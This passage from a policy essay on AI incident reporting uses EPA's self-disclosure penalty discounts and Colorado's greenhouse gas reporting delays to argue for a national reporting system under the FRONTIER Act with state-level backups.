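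The case for leniency is strongest when a deadline has already passed. Under the bill, each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Suppose a company discovers that it should have reported an incident 30 days ago, but an employee failed to pass it on. If the company reports now, it admits to 30 violations. The possible fine keeps growing if it stays silent, but it may never have to pay. A lower fine for prompt disclosure could persuade it to come forward.

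The penalty discount for confessing could be much smaller than at EPA. If audits exposed half of such omissions, a company would gain by confessing as long as the reduced penalty was less than half the full one. At the GHGRP's 1.25 percent chance of a visit, the discount would have to be nearly 99 percent. Frequent audits therefore let a regulator encourage confessions without waiving almost the entire penalty.

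EPA's penalty discount for self-reported violations would need one important change to work for AI companies. A company can't get the discount if it reports a violation after EPA has scheduled an inspection, but an AI company with a yearly audit would always have one scheduled. An AI rule could instead require companies to report a problem within a set time of discovering it, such as EPA's 21 days, and deny the discount once an auditor has asked about the problem.

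Leniency should apply only to the reporting violation, and the company should remain responsible for any harm. A company that promptly reports a stolen model should get a smaller fine for a reporting mistake, but people harmed by the theft should still be able to sue. ARI similarly would not give companies immunity for passing an examination.

Even with the right penalty discount, companies would probably confess mostly to minor problems, as Pfaff and Sanchirico found for EPA's Audit Policy. A company that had hidden dangerous test results would have much more to lose by admitting it.

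### Colorado and the missing federal tool

A national AI reporting system would depend on one agency to build and maintain its forms. Colorado recently had problems when it relied on a federal agency for this.

Colorado's decision to rely on companies' existing reports to EPA was sensible. State law required its air quality commission to consider these reports and fill any gaps, according to Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021). A second filing system would have made companies enter the same fuel figures twice. Colorado used the federal figures to plan its climate policies and measure progress toward its goals, as state officials Ferko and Martland (2025) explained in *Update Presentation to the Southern Ute Indian Tribe/State of Colorado Environmental Commission*. One of those goals is to cut emissions to half their 2005 level by 2030.

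Colorado had protected its reporting rule against federal changes, including a repeal, by incorporating a fixed version of EPA's regulation, but it still needed EPA's software. New Jersey, Maryland, Massachusetts and Minnesota refer to the federal regulation without fixing a version, and a repeal could make parts of their rules obsolete, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

EPA postponed the deadline for 2024 greenhouse gas data from March 31 to May 30, 2025, because its reporting software hadn't launched in time, according to Jones Day's *2024 GHG Reporting Deadline Extended* (2025). In January 2026, Colorado asked suppliers for quotes to help with its own reporting workbooks, according to *Colorado Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Workbooks* (2026) on the procurement site SamSearch.

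The workbooks weren't ready by Colorado's March deadline. Because EPA's tool was out of date for most reporters, the state said it would accept late reports. By July, Colorado had finished only a form for electric utilities, which used figures from another federal database. It then completed its other forms and kept an October 2 deadline, even though EPA's tool still couldn't accept 2025 data that month, according to National Law Review.

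Colorado therefore kept its program going, but with a delay of about six months. Its new forms may also make the data harder to compare with other states' figures. A state-made workbook lacks EPA's automatic checks and its comparisons with thousands of other plants, so Colorado would have to build these itself.

Software was one reason for the federal delay, but EPA (2026) said in its October notice that the extension would also let industries benefit from any changes it made to the 2025 requirements. A state that shares a federal tool can therefore lose it because of a policy decision as well as a technical failure.

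### The case for one national system

The case for a national AI reporting system is still strong, because a developer usually releases the same model in all fifty states, whereas a cement plant operates in one. If three states ask for a developer's hacking tests in three formats, the developer has to describe the same tests three times, and readers have to work out whether the differences mean anything. A company that discovers an incident shouldn't have to spend days comparing state definitions.

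A national agency could also compare all the developers, which a state might not be able to do because states generally can't impose reporting duties on companies that lack enough connection to them. Few people can competently examine a frontier model, so it would make more sense to put 40 of them in one federal office than to have several states compete for them. With one agency, fewer offices would hold confidential details about dangerous models, so thieves would have fewer targets.

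The FRONTIER Act would make several safeguards depend on federal action. Developers would publish transparency reports on their own websites, so those could continue if a government system failed. But they would have to send incident reports through a mechanism that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to build. If the mechanism was late, it would be unclear where the reports should go. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue over violations, but only after opting in under federal regulations, which the bill permits but doesn't require the Under Secretary to write.

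As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in these areas. A state in Colorado's position could create a form but might not be able to require anyone to use it.

Congress could keep most of the benefits of a national system and still provide a backup. It could publish a standard form that states are free to copy, and require developers to report by another secure route if the federal system is unavailable. States could automatically receive a copy of each incident report, with any dangerous details removed.

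ARI proposes a useful rule for overlapping laws, under which complying with a federal duty would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Companies could normally file one report for both. Congress would need to add that a federal duty doesn't count while an agency has suspended it. Otherwise, a company might avoid the state requirement by citing a federal report that no agency was collecting.
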